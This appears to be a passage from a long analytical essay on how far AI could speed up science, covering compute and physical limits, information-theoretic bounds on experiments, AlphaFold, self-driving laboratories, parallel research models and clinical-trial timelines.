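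Money looks like the first of these sources to run into a limit. If spending on AI chips kept growing 63% a year, it would pass $10 trillion in 2033 or 2034, about a twelfth of today's world economy, not counting buildings or electricity. Spending would probably have to slow long before then unless AI had made the economy much larger.

### How far away the ceiling is

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much further AI could improve within physical limits. It measures improvement in factors of ten of effective compute, so "6" means a million times more.

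For software, they compare AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that a future GPT-6 would need about 10^29 to train, which would make it five factors of ten less efficient if its calculations were as useful as the brain's. AI training could also become more efficient than human learning, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build a brain that fits in a skull. Davidson thinks that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 12 factors of ten, for a total of 9 to 17. The midpoint is 13, one factor of ten above the trillionfold that Forethought gives elsewhere.

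The estimate for chip technology rests on firmer physics. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and at room temperature it allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume that one calculation on eight-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so the best possible conventional chip would do 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 factors of ten. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further. But Davidson and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the current kind have only about a 200-fold improvement left.

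The estimate for chip production uses energy as the limit. AI chips consumed 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase. Capturing all of the sun's output would raise the limit by another factor of a billion.

| Source of growth | Factors of ten | Doublings |
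|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 (range 9 to 17) | 43 |
| Chip technology, current kind of chip | about 2 | 7 or 8 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 | 20 |
| Chip production, energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 17 |
| Chip production, all the sun's energy | about 14 | 47 |

The possible gains from software, chip technology up to Landauer's limit, and energy captured on Earth total 24 factors of ten, or about 80 doublings. The software figure is the largest and least certain. Its range spans a factor of 100 million, and nobody has measured the limit it describes.

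The two rows for chip technology reflect the disagreement between Modis and Kurzweil. If nothing replaces today's kind of chip, Modis was wrong about the date and height of the ceiling but right that one exists fairly close by. For Kurzweil to be right, a successor technology would have to deliver the other four factors of ten. Physics permits such a technology, but that is far from knowing how to build it.

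The S-curve objection is true, but with a ceiling this high it is of almost no use to a forecaster. On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate has fallen by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. That fraction is about one part in a trillion after 40 of the 80 doublings, and still only about 0.1% after 70. The S-curve and the plain exponential give practically the same forecast for the first 70 doublings, so learning that growth follows an S-curve would not change anyone's expectations for the next decade.

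A distant physical limit does not support the opposite forecast either. Clock speeds stopped rising because heat had become too expensive to remove, though chips were even further from Landauer's limit then than they are now. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that progress could slow long before it reaches the limits they estimate.

Critics making claims about the 2030s would do better to start from the nearer limits. Computing per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, and at that pace the 200-fold improvement left in current chips would be used up in about 12 years. Spending growth may have to slow sooner. If spending only kept pace with the economy, and chips kept improving at their recent 49% a year, the computing power sold would still double in less than two years, compared with nine months now.

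## How far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

A common reply to Kelly is that a cleverer scientist would need fewer experiments. Information theory sets a limit on how many fewer.

### The minimum number of tests

Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely hypotheses is true, and every test gives a yes or a no. Checking the hypotheses one at a time takes about 500,000 tests on average. Choosing tests on which half of the remaining hypotheses predict yes and half predict no takes only about 20 tests, because either answer eliminates half of them.

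No intelligence can beat this. Nineteen yes-or-no answers can come out in 2^19 = 524,288 different ways, which is too few for each of a million hypotheses to have its own pattern. In general, singling out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes an average of at least

log2(N)

tests, which for a million is 19.9.

If each test takes a week, good design shortens the search from about 9,600 years to 20 weeks. This seriously undermines the assumption that the number of experiments will stay about the same. But if each test is a five-year drug trial that can't start until the previous one ends, even a perfectly designed search takes a century.

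Real experiments usually fall short of a clean halving, because results can be wrong and hypotheses seldom divide evenly. Information theorists measure the loss in bits, one bit being the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A reliable test that comes out "yes" with probability p supplies

−p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 when p is a half, and close to 0 when the researcher can nearly always guess the answer beforehand. The table shows how many tests a million hypotheses would need if every test were of the same quality.

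| Kind of test | Bits per test | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, always right | 1 | 20 |
| Even split, wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 38 |
| Even split, wrong 25% of the time | 0.19 | 106 |
| 10% chance of "yes", always right | 0.47 | 43 |
| 1% chance of "yes", always right | 0.08 | 247 |

Experiments that split the possibilities evenly are hard to design. A chemist looking for the best catalyst cannot test whether it is in the first half of a list, and has to make one catalyst and measure how well it works. But the result is a number, and a measurement that can distinguish a thousand values provides up to ten bits of information. Similar catalysts also tend to perform similarly, so each result is evidence about many others.

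The bound applies to old evidence as well as new. If existing data already rule out all but a thousand of the million hypotheses, ten tests remain instead of twenty. The bound also assumes that somebody has put the true hypothesis on the list. Both points matter in the dispute over how much a superhuman AI could work out from existing data.

### Yudkowsky's argument that people waste evidence

Yudkowsky used the bound to defend Albert Einstein in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations contradicted the theory, and he answered that the theory was correct.

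Yudkowsky argues that Einstein's confidence in his theory was less foolhardy than it sounds. Finding the right theory among 100 million takes at least 27 bits of evidence. If a wrong theory has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test, the test supplies only about 20 bits. It would leave around a hundred candidates. So when Einstein first wrote down the right equations, he must already have had enough evidence to single them out. Since human brains use evidence inefficiently, he probably had far more than enough.

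The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that most theorists believe their theories and are wrong, so Einstein may just have been one of the lucky ones. Luck can replace some of the evidence. Suppose that a thousand theorists each narrow 100 million theories down to a thousand, which takes 17 bits of evidence, and then pick one at random. On average, one of them will be right, with ten bits less evidence than Yudkowsky's argument requires. That theorist may feel no more certain than the other 999, so it takes an experiment to find out which of them is right.

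*That Alien Message* (2008), a story by Yudkowsky, argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a code that turns out to be a series of pictures from another universe. Each picture is about four million bits, sent at one bit a second, and a new one arrives every ten years. By the third picture, people have worked out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its preferred one.

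Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but argues that this limit is very far above anything people achieve. His example treats general relativity as a hypothesis of about 29 bits, while an uncompressed webcam frame holds about seven million.

A story cannot show that the inference is possible, because its author decides what the characters discover. Experiments also matter more in this story than its moral suggests. When the humans finally act, they read the aliens' physics papers, learn from the aliens' experiments, and then trick alien laboratories into making proteins for them.

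### What a falling apple can reveal

The most detailed reply is *could a superintelligence deduce* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal argues that an AI could learn a great deal from the first few frames, including that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. Further frames quickly become less useful, and frame 21 contains almost nothing that the first 20 did not. Even millions of bits don't help if they are redundant or irrelevant to the question.

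A webcam cannot pick up the gravity between everyday objects. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed purpose-built equipment to measure such a force in the laboratory, including heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

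Without it, many explanations fit the video. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on things. The idea that all masses attract each other requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Even finer observations favoured Einstein over Newton, namely a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and a slight bending of starlight near the sun. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its apple and grass pictures were generated by software that contains neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

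Yudkowsky's claim was a little weaker than the one titotal attacks. Thinking of a theory takes less evidence than believing it. The spaceship is also close to the thought experiment that led Einstein to general relativity, in which a person in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. So an AI might well think of general relativity after seeing the apple. But it would think of many other theories too, and to build something, it would have to know which one was true. titotal has the better argument on that question: an AI could work out the laws of physics from the same experiments much faster than people did, but not without them.

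Scientists may still have more to learn from the data they already have. DeBardeleben, whose argument depends on measurements staying scarce, allows that machine reasoning may eventually get far more out of existing evidence. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes some early cases. Kozlov and colleagues used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records for unnoticed chemical reactions, and confirmed some of them with new experiments. Another team trained a model on laboratory records that included failed attempts to grow crystals. The conditions the model recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those experts chose.

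These gains are real but much smaller than Yudkowsky's story suggests, and neither system was close to a superintelligence. Ding adds that many failed experiments are never published, so some of the evidence an AI could use is only in notebooks.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would consider an AI that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

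*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a newspaper article on whether AI can make Einstein-style breakthroughs, describes one such model, Machina Mirabilis, which Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment with the lift. It once proposed that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the light quantum, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the facts.

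The largest model described so far is talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text meant to predate 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). A filter for anachronisms missed some later material, so talkie could still produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Poor scans are another problem. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

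These failures are weak evidence about what AI can do. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text. Today's training methods therefore cannot produce a leading model from pre-1911 writing alone, and a fair test may require AI that learns from less data.

An AI that proposed general relativity from the evidence available in 1915 would mainly demonstrate its own ability, because Einstein has already shown that this evidence was enough for somebody to propose it. To support Yudkowsky's claim that people waste evidence, the AI would have to propose the theory using only evidence from much earlier. The testers should also count any wrong theories it proposes just as confidently, or they will repeat the mistake Hanson pointed out.

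*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses Einstein's discovery of general relativity to argue that large language models cannot do this kind of science. The paper distinguishes abduction, which invents a new explanation, from deduction, which derives consequences from premises, and induction, which finds general rules in many observations. General relativity required abduction because Einstein had too few relevant observations for induction, and nobody can deduce the premises of a theory. Zahavy thinks language models lack the mechanism for abduction.

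If Zahavy is right about Einstein, a shortage of data did not prevent the discovery, which is a difficulty for Kelly's argument as well as for today's AI. Zhang reports an experiment from July 2026 in which an AI failed despite plentiful data. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping that it would find the law of gravity. It produced a different wrong law for each system. More observations of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the model did not search for one law that covered all the systems.

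That limit applies to one model. Zahavy's stronger claim that such systems are "structurally incapable" of the leap seems less plausible than it did in January, because in May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, although it combined ideas already in the literature.

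### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

Protein structure prediction is the best real example of computation replacing measurement. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. On The Technium, Kelly mocked a scenario in which a superhuman AI would "crack the protein folding problem for artificial proteins" within a few hours. Twelve years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of most single proteins, often about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. A prediction takes minutes or hours, whereas determining a structure experimentally can take months or years. By 2022, the company had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

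AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Experts check and annotate each structure that laboratories submit, and by 2020 there were about 170,000. Staff at the archive estimate that determining one again would cost about $100,000 on average, which puts the cost of AlphaFold's examples at about $17 billion. AlphaFold also relied on huge databases of protein sequences to detect which parts of related proteins tend to change together.

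Kelly's side can fairly claim that the quick answer came after half a century of slow measurement. Researchers had to determine those structures by experiment. Predictions are also worse where the archive has few examples. Ding gives the example of the flexible loops that antibodies use to bind their targets, which vary a great deal and appear too rarely in the training data.

The other side can reply that the measurements already existed. Measuring 200 million structures at $100,000 each would have cost $20 trillion, more than a thousand times the cost of the archive. Many of the predictions are less reliable than measurements, but they are still a very large return on old data.

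It is harder to say whether a better thinker could have done it sooner. A team led by Gustaf Ahdritz and Mohammed AlQuraishi found some evidence using OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2. It was nearly as accurate when trained on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, as when trained on all of them. The archive held about 10,000 structures by 2000, and about 50,000 in 2008, when Kelly was writing. So a superhuman AI might well have solved the problem then without any new experiments. This is only suggestive, because the sequence databases were much smaller in 2008, and AlphaFold's designers had the full archive to guide them.

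Kelly's scenario also involved designing new proteins, which still depends on testing. Many design programs use AlphaFold to score their candidates, and may end up producing proteins that score well but don't work. BindCraft is a method for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Ding reports that when its developers screened candidates with the newer AlphaFold 3, a substantial proportion of those that passed were false positives.

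AlphaFold suggests that AI may very quickly replace a great many further measurements in fields where people have already built a large, consistent archive of data. But few fields have anything like the Protein Data Bank, on which AlphaFold was trained.

### Measured savings from choosing experiments

Where data do not exist, AI can still choose what to measure. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a basic cycle in which the software summarises current knowledge, selects an experiment, turns it into instructions for the robots, analyses the result, updates its model and starts again.

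*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the choice as a formula. In words, the software picks the experiment with the highest

expected usefulness + information gained − cost − risk

with weights that say how much each term matters. The information term is the same quantity, in bits, as in the bound above. Usefulness is a separate term because laboratories usually want a good material more than a complete understanding of all the bad ones.

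Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much such choices save. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the software needs

The factor is the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a result, divided by the number needed with the software to reach the same result. If the reference method needs 60 experiments and the software needs 10, the factor is 6. The factor does not include how fast robots carry out each experiment.

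The published factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tend to be higher when more variables are involved, because random guessing does badly with many variables. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search for better palladium films, in which 100 chosen experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones. The simulation used a computer model built from laboratory data.

Of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, only seven come from new physical experiments. Most of the others come from replaying a search on old results, so the software can only choose conditions that somebody has already tried. The factor also depends on which result both methods have to match. In one experiment on the toughness of printed plastic structures, it was 18 for one result and 56 for another.

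The choice of reference method is a bigger problem, because most studies compare the software with random sampling, and scientists do not choose experiments at random. Only one of the listed factors comes from a comparison of learning software with human experts. The experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10, a factor of about 1.3, on a simulated problem with a single variable.

In a harder contest, with ten dimensions, software competed against 50 expert chemists to improve the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because of their knowledge of chemistry. By the fifteenth experiment the software had overtaken them on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. An AI that combined the chemists' knowledge with the software's method should do better than either.

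These factors greatly change the limits set by Amdahl's law. If a project spends half its time on experiments and AI speeds up only the other work, the limit is 2 times. If AI also cuts the number of equally long, successive experiments by a factor of 6, the limit rises to 12 times. With a factor of 1.3, it rises to only 2.6 times. For most problems of this kind, the saving compared with good scientists is probably between a factor of 1.3 and 6, but there are too few direct comparisons to say where.

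The bound also implies limits to the savings. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise sharply increased the number of experiments the software needed when the best conditions occupied a small, steep peak. The software's advantage over random sampling was largest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank, because random sampling also finds a good combination eventually.

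All of these studies also start with a known set of variables and a number to improve. They are much stronger evidence about optimizing a known process than about discovering why people age, where researchers do not yet know which variables matter.

### When simulation can stand in for a test

Simulation can shorten the list of candidates before the first experiment. In the work on printed plastic structures, software that started from the results of an engineering simulation needed a tenth as many physical tests as the same software without them.

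Simulation is well suited to predicting how plastic bends because engineers know the equations for how solids bend, can measure the plastic's properties separately, and can solve the equations quickly on a computer. Simulation becomes less useful as each of these conditions fails.

Simulating a system can take more computing power than is available, even when its rules are known. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* calls the underlying problem computational irreducibility, which means that for some systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to follow the rules step by step. A simulation may still run faster than the system itself, but greater intelligence does not make it possible to skip steps. This obstacle is sometimes smaller than it looks. Simulating the motion of every atom in a folding protein is extremely slow, but AlphaFold avoided most of that work by learning from known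 protein structures to predict the folded shape.

Missing facts are harder to overcome. DeBardeleben notes that a simulation's predictions depend on its model, its parameters, its numerical approximations and the measurements used to check it. In DeBardeleben's materials example, cutting ten thousand candidates to forty provides about 8 of the 13 bits of information needed to find the best one, provided that the simulation is right. If an error in the model has eliminated the best candidate, testing the remaining forty won't find it. Researchers can guard against this by occasionally making and testing a material that the simulation rejected.

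The missing facts matter most in the study of living cells. Plesa (2026) argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* that biologists lack instruments that are fast, measure many things at once and leave the cell alive. Fluorescent tags track proteins in a living cell in real time, but only three or four at once before the colours blend. Sequencing a cell's RNA measures the activity of thousands of genes, but kills the cell. Researchers can sequence a new batch of cells at each time point and join the results, but the average may describe a course that no single cell followed.

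Plesa concludes that the most important experiments on cells are impossible at any budget, while Amodei claims only that they are slow. Plesa is right about existing instruments. AI could help invent better ones, but their inventors would still have to build and test them.

Plesa's exception is the nerve cell. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse that still work today. They used a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage across a cell's membrane steady and records the current needed to do so, and that acts faster than the membrane can change. Solving the equations by hand took weeks, and a modern computer does it almost instantly. Reasoning from the equations is now much faster, but Hodgkin and Huxley needed the clamp's measurements to derive them.

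Once researchers have validated a simulation, they can use it many times without repeating the measurements. Sometimes they can validate it with existing records. For example, they could already check a model of normal human ageing against decades of medical histories, but they could not use those histories to check a model of how a new drug affects ageing, because nobody has yet grown old while taking the drug.

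## How far experiments can be made faster or run in parallel

### Throughput and serial depth

Adding laboratories raises throughput, the number of experiments that researchers finish in a month. It does much less to reduce serial depth, the length of the longest chain of experiments in which each needs the previous result.

Suppose a project consists of ten month-long steps, each depending on the one before. It would still take ten months if a hundred laboratories worked on it instead of one. If each laboratory took on a separate project of this kind, together they would finish a hundred times as many projects, but each project would still take ten months.

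Most projects contain some steps that depend on each other and some that don't. Let W be the total work in laboratory-months, D the length of the longest chain in months, and p the number of laboratories. If no laboratory stands idle while a step is ready to start, the project's duration T lies between two limits:

max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ D + (W − D)/p

For a project with 200 laboratory-months of work and a ten-month chain, this gives:

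| Laboratories | Shortest possible time (months) | Longest possible time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 40 | 48 |
| 20 | 10 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.2 |

The first 20 laboratories cut the time at least tenfold. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves less than two months.

Researchers can partly get round a chain of dependent experiments by starting a step before they know the result of the previous one. If a step has two possible results, and they already know what they would do after each, they can run both versions of the next step alongside it and ignore the one they turn out not to need. A hundred laboratories could cover the first six steps of the ten-step project in one month, since those take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 experiments, and the other four in the next month. The project would then take two months instead of ten. With ten possible results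 at each step, the same laboratories could cover only two steps a month, so the project would take five months. Covering all ten steps in one month would take 1,023 laboratories with two possible results per step, and more than a billion with ten.

Guessing ahead also fails when the next step needs the physical product of the last one, such as a generation of specially bred mice, or when nobody foresaw the result.

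Replacing an experiment with a simulation doesn't always remove the need to do steps in sequence either. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) count physical simulations among the problems that can't be split efficiently across extra processors.

### Trammell's model of parallel research

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its useful output, because making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. Phil Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, starts from this difference in a July 2026 report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

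In standard growth models, each extra researcher contributes less than the last, but enough researchers could still make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools like this "parallelization technology", which also includes software that lets teams of AI agents divide up a project.

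In the model, whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

effective research = the smaller of R and P

R stands for research inputs, such as researchers and their equipment, and P for the amount of research that current technology can divide, coordinate and recombine. Trammell thinks R has usually been scarcer. If AI multiplies the number of researchers very quickly, P may become scarcer.

This weakens the usual evidence for an intelligence explosion. Forethought's estimate that doubling the thinking put into software yields about 1.2 doublings of output is based on a period when there was probably room for more researchers, so it isn't evidence of what happens once that room runs out. Trammell still considers such estimates informative, because if software had improved more slowly than the inputs to research grew, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips would also be impossible under this model.

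There are three cases, depending on how fast P grows. To illustrate them, suppose that each doubling of technology makes the next one twice as hard, that research inputs quadruple with each doubling, and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Growth of parallelization technology | P multiplies, per doubling of technology, by | Months for each successive doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
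| At least as fast as research inputs | 4 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | Explosion, by month 24 |
| Faster than technology, slower than research inputs | 3 | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6, … | Slower explosion, by month 36 |
| Just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, … | No explosion |

Even without an explosion, automating research may raise the growth rate once. The two explosions in the table depend on the assumption that a round of research can become arbitrarily short, which Ord's minimum loop time would prevent.

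AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. They can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects that switching to them could bring a large one-time jump in P. But because they are so similar, they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

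Hardly anyone has studied how fast P grows. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train, and a fixed period to work on it. Researchers would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, then test how much that size increases with better coordination software.

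A larger group of agents gets further and so runs into harder problems, which makes it difficult to tell how much of a slowdown comes from crowding. One way to separate the two effects would be to compare 100 agents working for one day with ten agents working for ten days. Both groups put in the same total effort, so if the larger one makes less progress, the cause is crowding. The results would apply mainly to research with quick feedback, and little to a laboratory that waits months for each result.

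Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. The model mainly adds a reason to doubt forecasts of when it will happen.

### What robots and AI agents have sped up

Much of the time laboratories lose is spent connecting their equipment. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common format for describing to an AI agent what a device can measure, which settings can be changed and what safety limits apply. The company says this cuts the time needed to connect devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

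At the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, the neuroscientist Virginie Ruetten studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress. Her microscope rig used to need programs from seven vendors with no shared interface, and Anthropic reports that the Model Hardware Standard let her control all of it together. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the early trials by the software company noze, adding a camera to the rig used to take days and now takes minutes. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that another Janelia scientist, Arco Bast, had an AI agent steer a microscope through a sample of neurons in real time. These changes shorten preparation and handling, but not the processes that the scientists are watching.

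At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent using the standard ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. noze reports that the highest concentration in the first run was too strong to give a usable curve, so the agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and tried again without help.

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, uses lasers that must hold an extremely precise frequency. Four people had spent several months writing a program to restore the frequency after a disturbance. The program worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. Copies of Anthropic's Claude then spent a night proposing changes, testing them on the real laser and reading the results. According to noze, the resulting program succeeded in 695 of 700 blind tests, usually within seconds. In a separate campaign, Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours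 to tune the laser's controls, and cut the remaining error to about a tenth of what a specialist had achieved.

The 363 laser experiments ran at a rate of one every 2.6 minutes, and each could build on the ones before, so automation sped up work done in sequence. This was possible because a laser responds almost at once. If each experiment had to wait a day for cells to divide, the same number in sequence would take about a year.

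Google has also tested its agents in fields where experiments are slower. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected the Co-Scientist system to a partly automated reactor that grows thin materials from hot gases. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin, layered materials. The reactor produced a material with a similar layered structure, but the researchers need more experiments to confirm that its atoms are arranged as intended. In another test, the system adapted recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, and the researchers grew single-layer films of three known semiconductors on the first attempt. Co-Scientist also predicted how engineered bacteria would spread across a dish at different doses of a chemical, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements.

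Getting a film right on the first attempt shortens a chain of experiments by removing the failed rounds. However, all three semiconductors were well known, so a good recipe could draw on a large literature. Only one attempt involved a harder material, and it is the only one whose result is still uncertain.

Robots can also work longer hours. A week has 168 hours, and a person works about 40 of them, so a chain of short steps can go about four times faster even if no single step gets faster. Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, let an agent plan and run measurements on very cold semiconductors for up to six days at a time. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix, bake and analyse powders day and night. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, puts the laboratory's pace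 at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. Each powder still needs the same time in the oven, so this figure doesn't imply that discoveries come 100 times sooner.

### What still breaks

Small physical problems often stop these laboratories. According to Sisson, work at the A-Lab halts when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student may have to log in from bed to fix it. At the drug company Genentech, bubbles in a protein solution caused errors that Claude mistook for a software fault. It kept retrying in the same well, which made more bubbles, until people explained the problem. QuEra's agent couldn't diagnose broken hardware either, and it sometimes waited all night for permission to do something only slightly risky.

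These faults look fixable. Once the Genentech team had explained the bubbles, Claude handled them correctly for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson for later runs. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before anything moved. This is the right kind of test, though six faults is a small sample.

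Mistaken conclusions are a more serious problem, because a faster laboratory can also produce more of them in the same time. The A-Lab became famous in 2023 for a paper reporting that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.

Google found a similar error in its own work before publishing. In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described agents that design molecules, test them with robots and use the results to design the next batch. The agents found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. But in a search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, one candidate looked better until a control experiment showed that it didn't recognise myoglobin. The system then changed its design rules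 and did better in the next round, according to Zhang Mengran's *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the project. Scientists still check the designs and supervise the robots.

The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats proposing an experiment, carrying it out and confirming the result as separate achievements. One system it discusses, ChemAgents, physically carried out six multistep chemistry tasks and then a seventh in a new laboratory. People had prescribed all seven tasks, and nobody independently confirmed the products.

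Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) adds that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and that many scientists already struggle to get enough time on shared equipment.

### Clinical trials when discovery takes no time

Medicine has the longest waits for experimental results of any large field of research. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

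The discovery stage is already getting faster. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to each of 15 targets and succeeded with 14. This work can take a specialist weeks or months per target. Between 22 and 35% of Claude's designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. But besides binding to its target, a drug has to reach the right tissue, do little harm and make patients better.

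The American trade association BIO published the usual durations and success rates of trials in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

| Stage | Main purpose | Average duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Find a safe dose in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Look for a benefit in patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Confirm the benefit in a large group | 3.3 years | 58% |
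| Regulatory review | Decide whether to approve the drug | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole process | | 10.5 years | 8% |

*How to Improve R&D Productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimates that, before trials begin, drug companies need about four and a half years to find and refine a molecule and another year to test its safety in laboratories and animals. Including the trials, the total is about 16 years.

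Now suppose that an AI designs a perfect molecule in an instant on 1 January 2027, and that everything else takes the usual time:

- **January 2028:** the animal safety tests end.
- **Spring 2030:** phase I ends.
- **Late 2033:** phase II ends.
- **Early 2037:** phase III ends.
- **Mid-2038:** regulators approve the drug.

The whole process takes 11.5 years instead of 16, so it is only about 1.4 times faster. If trials don't change, a new drug would still take more than a decade to reach patients, even if discovery were instant.

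When regulators approve only 8% of the drugs that enter trials, companies have to start trials of about 13 drugs for each approval. Testing them one at a time could take generations, but companies can test many at once if they have enough money and patients. With better drugs, companies would need to test fewer for each approval, but no single trial would be shorter.

There is some evidence that AI can raise the share of drugs that succeed in clinical trials. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports successes in 21 of 24 completed phase I trials and 4 of 10 completed phase II trials. The phase I rate is well above the average. The phase II rate could easily be due to chance, since with only ten trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If both rates held and success rates in later stages didn't change, about 18% of drugs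 would get through clinical trials instead of 8%.

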